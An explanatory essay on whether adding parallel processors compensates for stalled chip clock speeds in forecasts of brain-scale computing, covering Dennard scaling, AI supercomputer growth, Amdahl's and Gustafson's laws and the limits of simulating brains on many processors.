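# Can parallel chips make up for slower gains in chip speed, and how much computing would a dog's brain take?

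## What is brain-scale computation, and why does chip speed matter to it?

Brain-scale computation is computing at roughly the rate of an animal's brain, which depends on how one counts the brain's activity. The idea comes from an old method of forecasting artificial intelligence, which estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs and projects the growth of computer performance to find the year when computers will catch up. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued along similar lines in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The method can also be applied to a dog's brain, which computers should match sooner because it would perform fewer operations per second.

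For decades, computers improved largely because each new processor, the component that carries out a program's instructions, ran faster than the last. These speed gains mostly stopped in the mid-2000s, and chip makers began putting several processors on a chip. The forecast now relies heavily on the assumption that a thousand slow processors are worth as much as one processor a thousand times faster.

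### The crossing-lines argument

The forecaster first estimates the brain's computing power in operations per second. They then chart how the performance of past computers, often measured per dollar, has risen over the years, and extend the trend. The forecast is the date when the trend reaches the estimate for the brain.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled first estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s. He compared switching operations in the brain with switching in circuits and got about a trillion operations per second, when the computers available to AI researchers managed about a million. Transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, and at that pace a millionfold gap would take three decades to close at a fixed price. But Intel had begun selling a whole computer on a chip, and even then Moravec thought that an effort on the scale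 of the Apollo programme might connect a million of them and close the gap in about ten years.

Estimating a brain's computing power in operations per second assumes that a single figure exists and that operations per second are the resource that matters. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second plausible as enough for a human brain's tasks, a ten-thousandfold range. The faster computers improve, the less this uncertainty affects the predicted date of brain-scale computing, so the growth rate matters at least as much as the neuroscience. If performance doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than seven years, and the whole range covers about 27. If performance doubles once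 a decade, the same error moves the date by 33 years, and the range covers more than a century.

Extending the trend assumes that growth will continue and that "computer performance" is a single quantity. In a 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the median researcher's machine or on the most powerful machine available to any researcher. The distinction matters because a supercomputer may reach the brain's estimated computing power decades before a cheap desktop machine does.

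Treating the date when hardware reaches brain-scale computation as the date when comparable AI arrives assumes that someone will have written or trained software that uses the hardware well. Carlsmith points out that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized this assumption and gave further arguments for it. Moravec thought computing power set the pace of AI. By Moravec's account, his adviser John McCarthy held nearly the opposite view, that existing computers were good enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

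Machine learning has made the software objection easier to quantify, because training a system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup>, a billion times as many, to train. A computer able to run a brain-like system could therefore be far less powerful than the one needed to create it.

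### What the speed figures measure

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers written as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. Older sources often use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Moravec (2003) compared the work in one instruction to adding two 10-digit numbers. The two units are not interchangeable, but people often treat them as if they were in forecasts this imprecise.

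Carlsmith lists the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. A person doing one sum per second would need around three million years to do what the chip does in one second.

Clock rate, unlike FLOP/s, is the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. At 4 gigahertz (GHz), a processor takes four billion steps a second, and each lasts a quarter of a nanosecond, in which light travels about 7.5 centimetres. A chip with that clock rate would have to complete 25,000 operations in every step to reach 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so a high FLOP/s figure implies that many operations run in parallel.

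Throughput is the total work completed each second, and latency is the delay before any one result arrives. A bakery with a hundred ovens, each baking one loaf an hour, can make a hundred loaves an hour, but each loaf still takes an hour. Adding ovens raises throughput without reducing latency.

Bandwidth is the amount of data that can move each second between a processor and its memory, or between chips. High bandwidth can come with very high latency. A lorry carrying a thousand 10-terabyte disks on a ten-hour drive delivers nearly 280 gigabytes per second, far more than a home internet connection, but the first byte takes ten hours to arrive.

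FLOP/s figures don't account for memory or data movement, a limitation Carlsmith acknowledges. Arithmetic units sit idle if data doesn't reach them in time. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain, ahead of raw processing power.

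### Neurons, and what it would mean to match a brain

A neuron is a cell specialized for sending and receiving signals. It takes in signals on branching extensions called dendrites, which change the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the places where it meets other neurons. Those meeting places are synapses. At a typical synapse the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers often reduce the size of that push to one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. (Real neurons also signal in other ways, and how many of these a model can ignore is an open question.)

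Brains compute with very large numbers of slow parts. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that a neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times per second. A 4 GHz processor steps four million times faster.

People speak of "matching" a brain when they mean quite different projects, and the computing bill depends on which one they have in mind.

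One project is to simulate a network of neurons, using a program that keeps track of many model neurons and passes spikes between them. The network can have as many neurons as a dog's brain, yet have largely guessed wiring and do nothing a dog does. In the sections that follow, "simulation" means any computer model of a network of neurons, whether or not it behaves like the animal.

Emulating an animal asks for much more. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word from computer science, where one machine can run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. An emulation of a brain reproduces the internal causes of its behaviour, at some chosen level of detail, and so behaves like the original for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very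 well. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, though, and it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory or report that it was missing. (They call the diary model a "simulation", which is narrower than the loose sense above.)

The size of a brain simulation is a poor guide to how close researchers are to emulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations of simplified neurons, run on large clusters of graphics chips, that approach the scale of a human brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a model worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models had reproduced some specific behaviours.

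The remaining project is to match the animal's abilities by any means that work. A robot that herds sheep as well as a collie would count, even if nothing inside it resembled a neuron. This project is the closest to Carlsmith's question, and he uses a bridge to explain why it is awkward. Suppose the only bridge over a river is steel and you want to build one from bricks. You can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the job of the steel, but that won't tell you the smallest number that would do. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until you say what the comparison is for.

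### Why chips stopped getting faster

Two regularities drove the upward line on the forecasters' charts, and it is easy to confuse them.

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's logic, on a single chip. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1959, as *Computing beyond Moore's Law* recounts. In 1975, he revised the pace to roughly every two years, according to New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026). Doubling every two years gives 32 times as many transistors after a decade, but does not by itself make them faster.

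Dennard scaling supplied the speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, it switches faster and the heat from each square millimetre of chip stays the same. The reason lies in a short formula for the power a chip uses in switching:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance measures how much electric charge a circuit must take on to reach a given voltage, and it falls as the parts and the wires between them shrink. Each time the circuit switches, it uses energy proportional to its capacitance times the voltage squared. Frequency, here the clock rate, sets how often the circuit switches.

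The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) says a typical generation shrinks by a factor of 1.4 in each direction. The table applies the formula to one square millimetre of chip, first with the voltage falling as Dennard prescribed and then with the voltage constant. The last two columns are calculated from the same formula.

| Change over one generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
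|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates in the area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each gate | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If voltage falls with each generation, a chip can have twice the gates and a 40 percent faster clock without producing more heat, but if voltage stays fixed, the same improvements double the heat every generation. The Council put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, so a chip already near that limit would need to shed 260 watts one generation later and 520 watts the generation after.

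The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, whose height is called the threshold voltage, and heat always gives a few electrons enough energy to get over it. According to the Council's figures, the leakage grows about tenfold for each 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Thresholds were historically around 800 millivolts, where the leakage was too small to matter, but cutting them to 400 would multiply it by 10,000. Designers also couldn't lower only the supply voltage, because a transistor slows down as its supply voltage gets closer to its threshold. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives the practical minimum for the supply voltage as about 1 volt and adds a second limit, an insulating layer inside the transistor that leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick. It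 dates the end of rising clock rates to 2007, while other accounts put it a year or more earlier.

Design choices as well as physics slowed the growth in clock rates. Horowitz (2014) notes that in the 1990s voltages fell more slowly, and clock rates rose faster, than Dennard's scaling rules prescribed. Clock rates could rise faster because designers had chips do less work in each clock step. By the Council's figures, a step shrank from 60–90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 by 2003–2004, and shortening it further added little performance and a lot of heat. So chips had for years been producing more heat than Dennard's rules allowed, and designers exhausted the gains from shorter steps at about the time voltages stopped falling.

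Chip speeds have remained stalled while Moore's law has continued without Dennard scaling. Aimone (2017), in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, put common processors at about 4 GHz, roughly the same speed as ten years earlier, although chip features had shrunk from about 65 nanometres to about 10.

### What this does to the forecast

Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years, a total increase of more than 600-fold. But a 2009 industry roadmap, which the Council cites, projected that the clock rates of the fastest single processors would at most double each decade. A forecaster who plots the speed of one processor now gets a nearly flat line, which delays the projected date of brain-scale computation by decades, but the combined throughput of all the processors one can afford keeps rising.

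The second approach uses less energy. The Council reports that across Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, with manufacturing improvements factored out, power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. At that rate, two processors with half the performance use about 60 percent of the power of the single fast one, for the same total throughput. But that throughput is only useful if the work can be split between the two processors, and the Council warned that splitting it requires new software and suits only some kinds of program.

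Two questions remain for anyone extending the old chart. The first is whether more processors can replace faster ones for the kind of work a brain does. The brain's neurons are slow, which gives some reason to hope so, but they are connected by wiring that a room full of chips does not have. The second is whether the operation count was the right target, since a machine could reach a dog's number and still have no software that behaves like a dog.

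## How much of the growth in computing has come from using more chips?

Roughly half of the recent growth in the largest AI machines has come from adding chips, and the other half from improving them. Much of the improvement in each chip also comes from parallelism, because designers have added many more arithmetic units while leaving the clock rate nearly unchanged. Whether computing is slowing down therefore depends on whether one measures clock rate or total computing power.

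### Four measures of speed

Clock rates have hardly changed since the mid-2000s, and the largest machines often run slower than a desktop computer. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, put the Chinese machine LineShine first in June 2026, with processors running at 1.55 GHz, or 1.55 billion steps per second. It has 45,360 processors, each with 304 cores (independent processing units on the same chip), and each core completes about 100 operations per step. Multiplying these three numbers by the clock rate gives 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. A desktop chip from 2005 could have had a higher clock rate, so LineShine's advantage over it comes from the other three numbers.

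Single-thread speed is closer to what a user notices. A thread is a series of instructions that a processor carries out in order. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* gives the example of a web browser, which runs much of a page's code in one thread, so adding cores won't make the page load instantly. Single-thread speed can still rise at a fixed clock rate if the processor completes more instructions in each step. According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, each chip generation used to complete 1.4 times as many instructions per step as the last, which together with a faster clock doubled performance. The doubling ended once the clock rate stalled.

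Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, still found gains on a standard single-thread test. He attributed them mainly to compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions, because newer compilers find parts of the test that can run in parallel. Some of the measured growth in single-thread speed is therefore growth in parallelism. In an earlier version of his chart, he had attributed a slight rise to better power management and to "turbo" modes that adjust the clock rate as a program runs.

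Throughput per chip has kept rising quickly, though estimates of the rate vary with the chips and the number format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, found growth of 36 percent a year for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a shorter format common in AI. It also gives about 20 percent a year for raw operations, excluding gains from special circuits and shorter numbers. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study by Del Sozzo and colleagues that found a doubling every 1.43 years, or 62 percent a year, for Nvidia's data-centre chips alone.

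The largest machines have grown faster than the chips inside them. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading AI machines grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from 2019 to 2025. They cite a yearly factor of 1.45 for the top machine in the TOP500 ranking between 1994 and 2023, but that figure is probably too low. Hatfield (2019), in *Supercomputer trend data*, found that the number of cores in the top-ranked machine rose from 140 to 10.6 million in 21 years, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year. If total throughput had grown by a factor of only 1.45 each year, each core would have become about 30 times slower over that period.

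"Chip speed is slowing" is a fair description of the clock rate and single-thread speed, and a wrong one for throughput:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 2007–2017 | about 0% | no steady growth |
| Single-thread speed | since the mid-2000s | slight | no steady rate |
| Throughput per AI chip, 16-bit | 2008–2025 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Top-ranked supercomputer, 64-bit | 1994–2023 | 45% or more | 1.9 years or less |
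| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 150% | 9 months |

### How a chip does more at the same clock rate

The simplest way to do more calculations at once is to give the chip more arithmetic units. Graphics processors have thousands, because drawing a picture takes the same calculations for millions of pixels, which made them a good starting point for AI chips. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's GTX 280, a graphics card from 2008, at 6.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, reaches 8 × 10<sup>13</sup>, about 130 times as much. At a clock rate of 2 GHz, the Blackwell Ultra would do 40,000 operations in every step.

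With 16-bit numbers and its matrix units, the same Blackwell chip reaches 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, another 31-fold gain. At 2 GHz, that is 1.25 million operations per step.

A chip stores numbers in binary digits, or bits. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three. Shorter numbers need much smaller circuits because multiplying them involves fewer single-digit products. In long multiplication by hand, two six-digit numbers require 36 of these products, compared with nine for two three-digit numbers. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move.

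Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, reduce the work of fetching numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, so each number is used four times. A matrix unit can fetch the numbers once and do the whole calculation with a single instruction. This helps neural networks a great deal because they consist largely of such grid multiplications, but it makes little difference to programs that do few of them.

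Epoch's figures for the V100, a chip released in 2017, show the separate effects of using lower precision and tensor cores. The chip performs 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, 3.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> with 16-bit numbers, and 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> when its tensor cores do the 16-bit work. Only the last figure matches the 10<sup>14</sup> that Carlsmith lists for this chip. A program that needed 32-bit numbers and couldn't use the tensor cores would run at roughly an eighth of the tensor-core speed.

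Even shorter number formats widen the gap. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which is rated at 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> in 8-bit and 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> in 4-bit. The same hardware is therefore rated 126 times faster in 4-bit than in 64-bit. LineShine, which has no AI chips, gains only 3.6-fold when it mixes in shorter numbers, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) notes. A forecast that joins old 64-bit figures to new 4-bit ones will greatly overstate growth. Growth from shorter formats is also close to running out, since a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more.

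Chipmakers have also made chips larger. Nvidia's B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, which software treats as a single chip. Its 16-bit throughput is a little over twice that of the older H100. Whether this counts as a better chip or as more chips depends on whether one counts packages or pieces of silicon.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled only every four years. At that rate, they grow less than sixfold in a decade, compared with about twentyfold for arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and bandwidth bigger bottlenecks for brain simulations than processing power, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to progress in those simulations.

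Newer chips do better on some tasks that depend heavily on memory. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch's estimates of how many long requests to a language model a chip can serve at once. By these estimates, Nvidia's GB300, in wide use in 2026, can serve eight times as many as the H200 from 2024, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic. Epoch expects the next platform, Vera Rubin, to bring a further 2.2-fold gain. These figures are modelled, and when Epoch checked them against a real language model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

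### From 28,000 chips to more than half a million

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and 2025. Each had to sit on one campus, use chips suited to AI, and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Among the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, the number of chips per machine grew about 1.6 times a year. The throughput of each chip grew at about the same rate, so total performance grew about 2.5 times a year. Chips in general improved more slowly, probably because the owners of the biggest machines buy the best chips available.

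The rates have two weaknesses. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues calculated each machine's performance by multiplying its chip count by the maker's advertised maximum per chip, which real programs don't reach. They assume that training runs reach 40 percent of that maximum.

In January 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge, with 27,648 V100 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which the company xAI built in Memphis with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 57 times the throughput of Summit, with 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as powerful. The leader's chip count rose and fell in between. China's Sunway OceanLight had about 108,000 chips in 2021, while the Meta machine that led in mid-2024 had slightly fewer than Summit but seven times its throughput. From Summit to Colossus, throughput grew about 1.9 times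 a year rather than 2.5, because Summit was unusually large for its time.

Growth has since sped up. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI measures each site in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak throughput of one H100. In late November 2026, it ranked Colossus 2, also in Memphis, as the largest, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment.

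In *SpaceX*, Heffernan (2026) quotes Elon Musk's September count of 110,000 GB200 chips and 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, with more on the way. Each has about 2.5 times the 16-bit throughput of an H100, so these 550,000 chips would amount to nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's estimate. By this count, Colossus 2 has almost three times as many chips as the first Colossus had in March 2025, and each is about 2.5 times as powerful, so the growth in computing still comes almost equally from using more chips and from using faster ones.

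Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. Earlier in November, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW, behind a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. A large site is not necessarily one large computer, because its buildings may not be networked together and its owner may divide it among several customers.

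The computing used to train AI models has also grown because companies train them for longer. Heffernan cites Epoch's breakdown for leading models since 2018, in which the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the length of the training run by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a quarter of that growth.

### A tenfold gain without better chips

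If chips had stopped improving in March 2025, a machine with ten times the throughput of Colossus would need ten times as much of everything. The last column of the table shows the same gain if all the growth rates of Pilz and colleagues continue.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Tenfold gain, same chips | Tenfold gain, on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 2 million | about 650,000 |
| Power | 300 MW | 3,000 MW | about 1,700 MW |
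| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $70 billion | about $35 billion |
| Time needed | | 4.9 years | 2.5 years |

The 4.9-year figure depends on the number of chips in the largest machine continuing to grow by a factor of 1.6 each year. Pilz and colleagues compare Colossus's power use to that of 250,000 American households, so the machine with unimproved chips would use as much power as 2.5 million households. They also estimate that the buildings cost about $10 billion per 1,000 MW, which would add about $30 billion to the cost of the machine.

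A machine with ten times as many of the same chips costs ten times as much, so its throughput per dollar is unchanged. This matters for the crossing-lines forecast, which often uses computer performance at a fixed price. Adding chips lets the richest buyer afford the brain's estimated operations per second sooner, but a laboratory with a fixed budget still has to wait for better or cheaper chips. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips became 30 percent more cost-effective each year, doubling every 2.6 years, and Heffernan cites a later Epoch figure of 49 percent a year since 2023. Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computer the forecast refers to, and that question has become more important as the gap between the largest machines and the rest has grown.

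### How long can the machines keep growing?

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030 and projected a machine with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 9,000 MW, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They thought the machine would be affordable and that chip makers could supply the chips, which would be between 1 and 27 percent of annual production by then. Electricity looked like the tightest limit, because no industrial site had ever used nearly so much.

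So far, builders are ahead of this projection. It put the largest machine at 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, and Epoch AI recorded a site with 760,000 at the end of May. The projection for 2028 is 3 million, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million at the start of that year. But for 2030, Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's data, puts the largest site at 5.1 million, about a quarter of the 20 million that the trend requires. This may partly be because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and work on the biggest sites of 2030 may not have begun.

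Power plans show the same shortfall. The largest site on Epoch's list, which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, in line with the trend for that year but far short of 9,000. Developers want to build a 9,000 MW site in Utah, but Kiplinger reports that it would use more electricity than the whole state does, and that local opposition and lawsuits have delayed its start.

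A lack of money has not stopped the growth yet. According to Heffernan, Anthropic rents all of the first Colossus for $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, the rent would cover the estimated $7 billion of hardware in under six months, though the owner also has to pay for electricity, staff and buildings. Builders can keep raising money while customers pay such prices. Pilz and colleagues make all their projections conditional on AI earning enough to justify the spending.

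ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that big AI companies have already bought so much memory and other hardware that other buyers struggle to get any. Tom's Hardware reports that only 27 new machines joined the Top500 supercomputer ranking in November 2026, the fewest in its history, and that the combined throughput of all 500 had risen by just 4.4 percent in six months. Scientists who depend on public supercomputers are gaining little from the growth in AI data centres.

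Growth is likely to continue until about 2028 because of sites already under construction. After that, much depends on whether companies can find several thousand megawatts in one place or can spread a training run over several sites. Pilz and colleagues expect more companies to use several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Each site then needs less power, but the chips have to exchange their results over much longer distances.

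## When can many processors replace one faster one?

Many processors can replace one faster processor when the work splits into parts that don't have to wait for each other, and when exchanging results takes little time compared with the work. A thousand processors speed up only the parts of a program that can be divided among them, and they spend some of their time communicating, while one processor that is a thousand times faster speeds up the whole program. A task that is one long chain of steps doesn't suit parallel chips, but brain simulation and training AI systems do, up to limits that researchers dispute.

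### Fixed problems and growing ones

Take a program that runs for one unit of time on a single processor. Let s be the share of that time that goes on work only one processor can do, such as loading the data or deciding what comes next. N processors can split the remaining 1 − s equally, so the program now takes s + (1 − s)/N. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967:

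speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If the serial share s is 1 percent and the number of processors N is 1,000, the speedup is 1/(0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91. Adding more processors barely helps, because the serial 1 percent still takes just as long and caps the speedup at 100. A single processor 100 times faster than the original would finish sooner than the 1,000 processors, even though together they perform ten times as many operations per second.

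Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson argued that people who get a larger machine tend to run larger problems on it, and that the serial part often doesn't grow with the problem. His formula starts from the running time on the parallel machine. If that time is 1, and serial work takes a share s of it, a single processor would need s for the serial work and N(1 − s) for the rest. Adding the two gives Gustafson's law:

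speedup = N − s(N − 1)

With the same 1 percent and the same 1,000 processors, the speedup is now 990.

| Processors | Fixed problem (Amdahl), s = 1% | Growing problem (Gustafson), s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 990,000 |

The two laws don't contradict each other, because s is a share of a different total in each. In Gustafson's case, a single processor would need 990 units of time for the enlarged problem and spend only 0.01 of a unit on serial work. With that serial share, about 0.001 percent, Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of 990.

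Strong scaling means using more processors to solve the same problem sooner, and weak scaling means using them to solve a proportionally larger problem in the same time. Brain simulation needs both. A team that doubles its machine to simulate twice as many neurons at the same speed relies on weak scaling. But a dog has a fixed number of neurons, so if a dog-sized network runs ten times slower than the animal, only strong scaling will let it match the animal's speed.

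Weak scaling also works less well if the work grows faster than the problem's size. When a method's running time rises with the cube of the problem's size, twice as many processors can handle a problem only 26 percent larger in the same time. Brain models mostly avoid this because their work depends largely on the number of synapses, which grows in proportion to the number of neurons as long as each neuron keeps the same number of connections.

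### What communication costs

Processors that share a job also have to exchange results. For a program that proceeds in steps, a rough formula is

time per step = work/N + latency + data/bandwidth

Here "work" is the time one processor would need for the whole step, and data divided by bandwidth is the time to deliver the contents of a message.

Adding processors shrinks only the work term. Suppose a step takes one processor a full second, latency is 10 microseconds, and each processor must receive a megabyte at 100 gigabytes per second, which takes another 10 microseconds. A thousand processors finish the step in 1,020 microseconds, a speedup of 980. With 100,000 processors the speedup is about 33,000. With 10 million it is just under this machine's limit of 50,000, and the processors spend almost all their time waiting.

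Builders can add bandwidth by laying more cables. Latency is harder to reduce, because no signal travels faster than light. In *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, Végh (2019) puts a signal's round trip across a stadium-sized supercomputer at about a microsecond. A 1 GHz processor takes 1,000 steps in that time.

Adding processors to a badly organised machine can even slow it down. If one processor hands out the work and needs a microsecond for each of the others, a one-second job runs fastest on 1,000 processors, with a speedup of 500. On 10,000 processors, the speedup drops to 99, because handing out the work takes 10 milliseconds. Programmers avoid this by having each processor that has received its instructions pass them on to others. The number of processors with instructions then doubles every round, so 14 rounds are enough to reach 10,000.

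How much speed a program loses when it is split across many processors depends on how often they must exchange data. The test behind the Top500 ranking solves a huge set of equations and needs little communication. Végh notes that the same supercomputers reach a share of their rated speed that is 100 to 1,000 times smaller on HPCG, a test that better resembles everyday scientific work. He blames communication between processors for most of the gap. But HPCG also reads far more data from memory for each operation, which would slow down even a single chip.

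Memory limits brain models in the same way. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* predicts how fast simulations would run if reading from memory were the only constraint. A computer with fast memory could simulate about 16,000 neurons in real time using the simplest model in the comparison, but fewer than two using the most detailed. Each added computer brings more memory bandwidth, so simulating a billion of the simplest neurons in real time would take around 60,000 such computers if communication between them added no delay.

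### The hundred-step rule

The brain is the best argument that slow parts working in parallel can be enough. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people perform complex recognition tasks in about half a second. If each neuron takes 5 milliseconds, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row to recognise a face, so its power must come from the enormous number of neurons working at each step. This limit became known as the hundred-step rule.

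The rule is good news for parallel chips, because it implies that recognition needs only a short chain of steps that must run in order. ResNet-152, the image-recognition program Carlsmith used as an example, supports this. It passes a picture through 152 layers in turn, so its chain is about as long as the brain's.

Chips also have plenty of time for each 5-millisecond step. In that time, a 4 GHz processor completes 20 million clock cycles, and processors could send 5,000 one-microsecond messages one after another. So neither the stalled clock rate nor the speed of light rules out chips keeping pace with an animal.

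But the hundred-step rule doesn't measure how much work each step contains. Within those 5 milliseconds, a neuron may perform a complicated calculation in its dendrites that would take a chip many operations. Chips also have to fetch connection strengths from memory and send all their spikes through a shared network, whereas the brain stores the strengths at the synapses, where it uses them, and has a physical fibre for each connection. The rule therefore shows that many slow processors can replace a faster one in a brain, where the wiring already exists, but not whether chips can move data fast enough to do the same.

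It also covers only quick acts. A person who spends ten minutes on a chess move has time for 120,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, many of which may depend on earlier ones, and learning takes even longer.

*Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* proposes that the brain has another advantage in getting around the limits of Amdahl's law, because it apparently has no central signal to keep its neurons in step. That seems too strong. Without a common signal, neurons don't all have to wait for the slowest one, but a neuron still can't respond to a spike that hasn't arrived, so any chain of such dependencies remains serial.

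### The case against simulating brains on many processors

Végh argues that parallel processors can speed up brain simulation by a factor of only about 10,000, however many are used. He concludes that conventional processors can't simulate a whole brain, least of all in real time.

Végh's derivation starts from the fact that simulators commonly advance all their neurons together in steps of one millisecond of biological time. No processor may run ahead of the others, because its neurons could then miss spikes that the others have yet to send. He treats this millisecond as the machine's true clock period, a million times longer than the nanosecond period of a 1 GHz processor. He then assumes that a run must contain about one millisecond of serial time. In a 10-second run, that is a serial share of 1/10,000, which by Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 10,000.

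The cap depends heavily on the length of the run. By Végh's own figures, the same reasoning gives a cap of 10 million for a run of several hours. It is hard to see why a longer run should make a machine a thousand times better at sharing work.

Treating the millisecond as serial time is also doubtful. The processors update neurons in parallel during each step, so the millisecond is a deadline, and only the part of it they lose to waiting and communication limits the speedup. Suppose one millisecond of a large brain's activity takes a single processor 1,000 seconds to compute, and each step also needs 100 microseconds of communication. The maximum speedup is then 1,000 seconds divided by 100 microseconds, or 10 million. About 1.1 million processors would keep pace with the animal.

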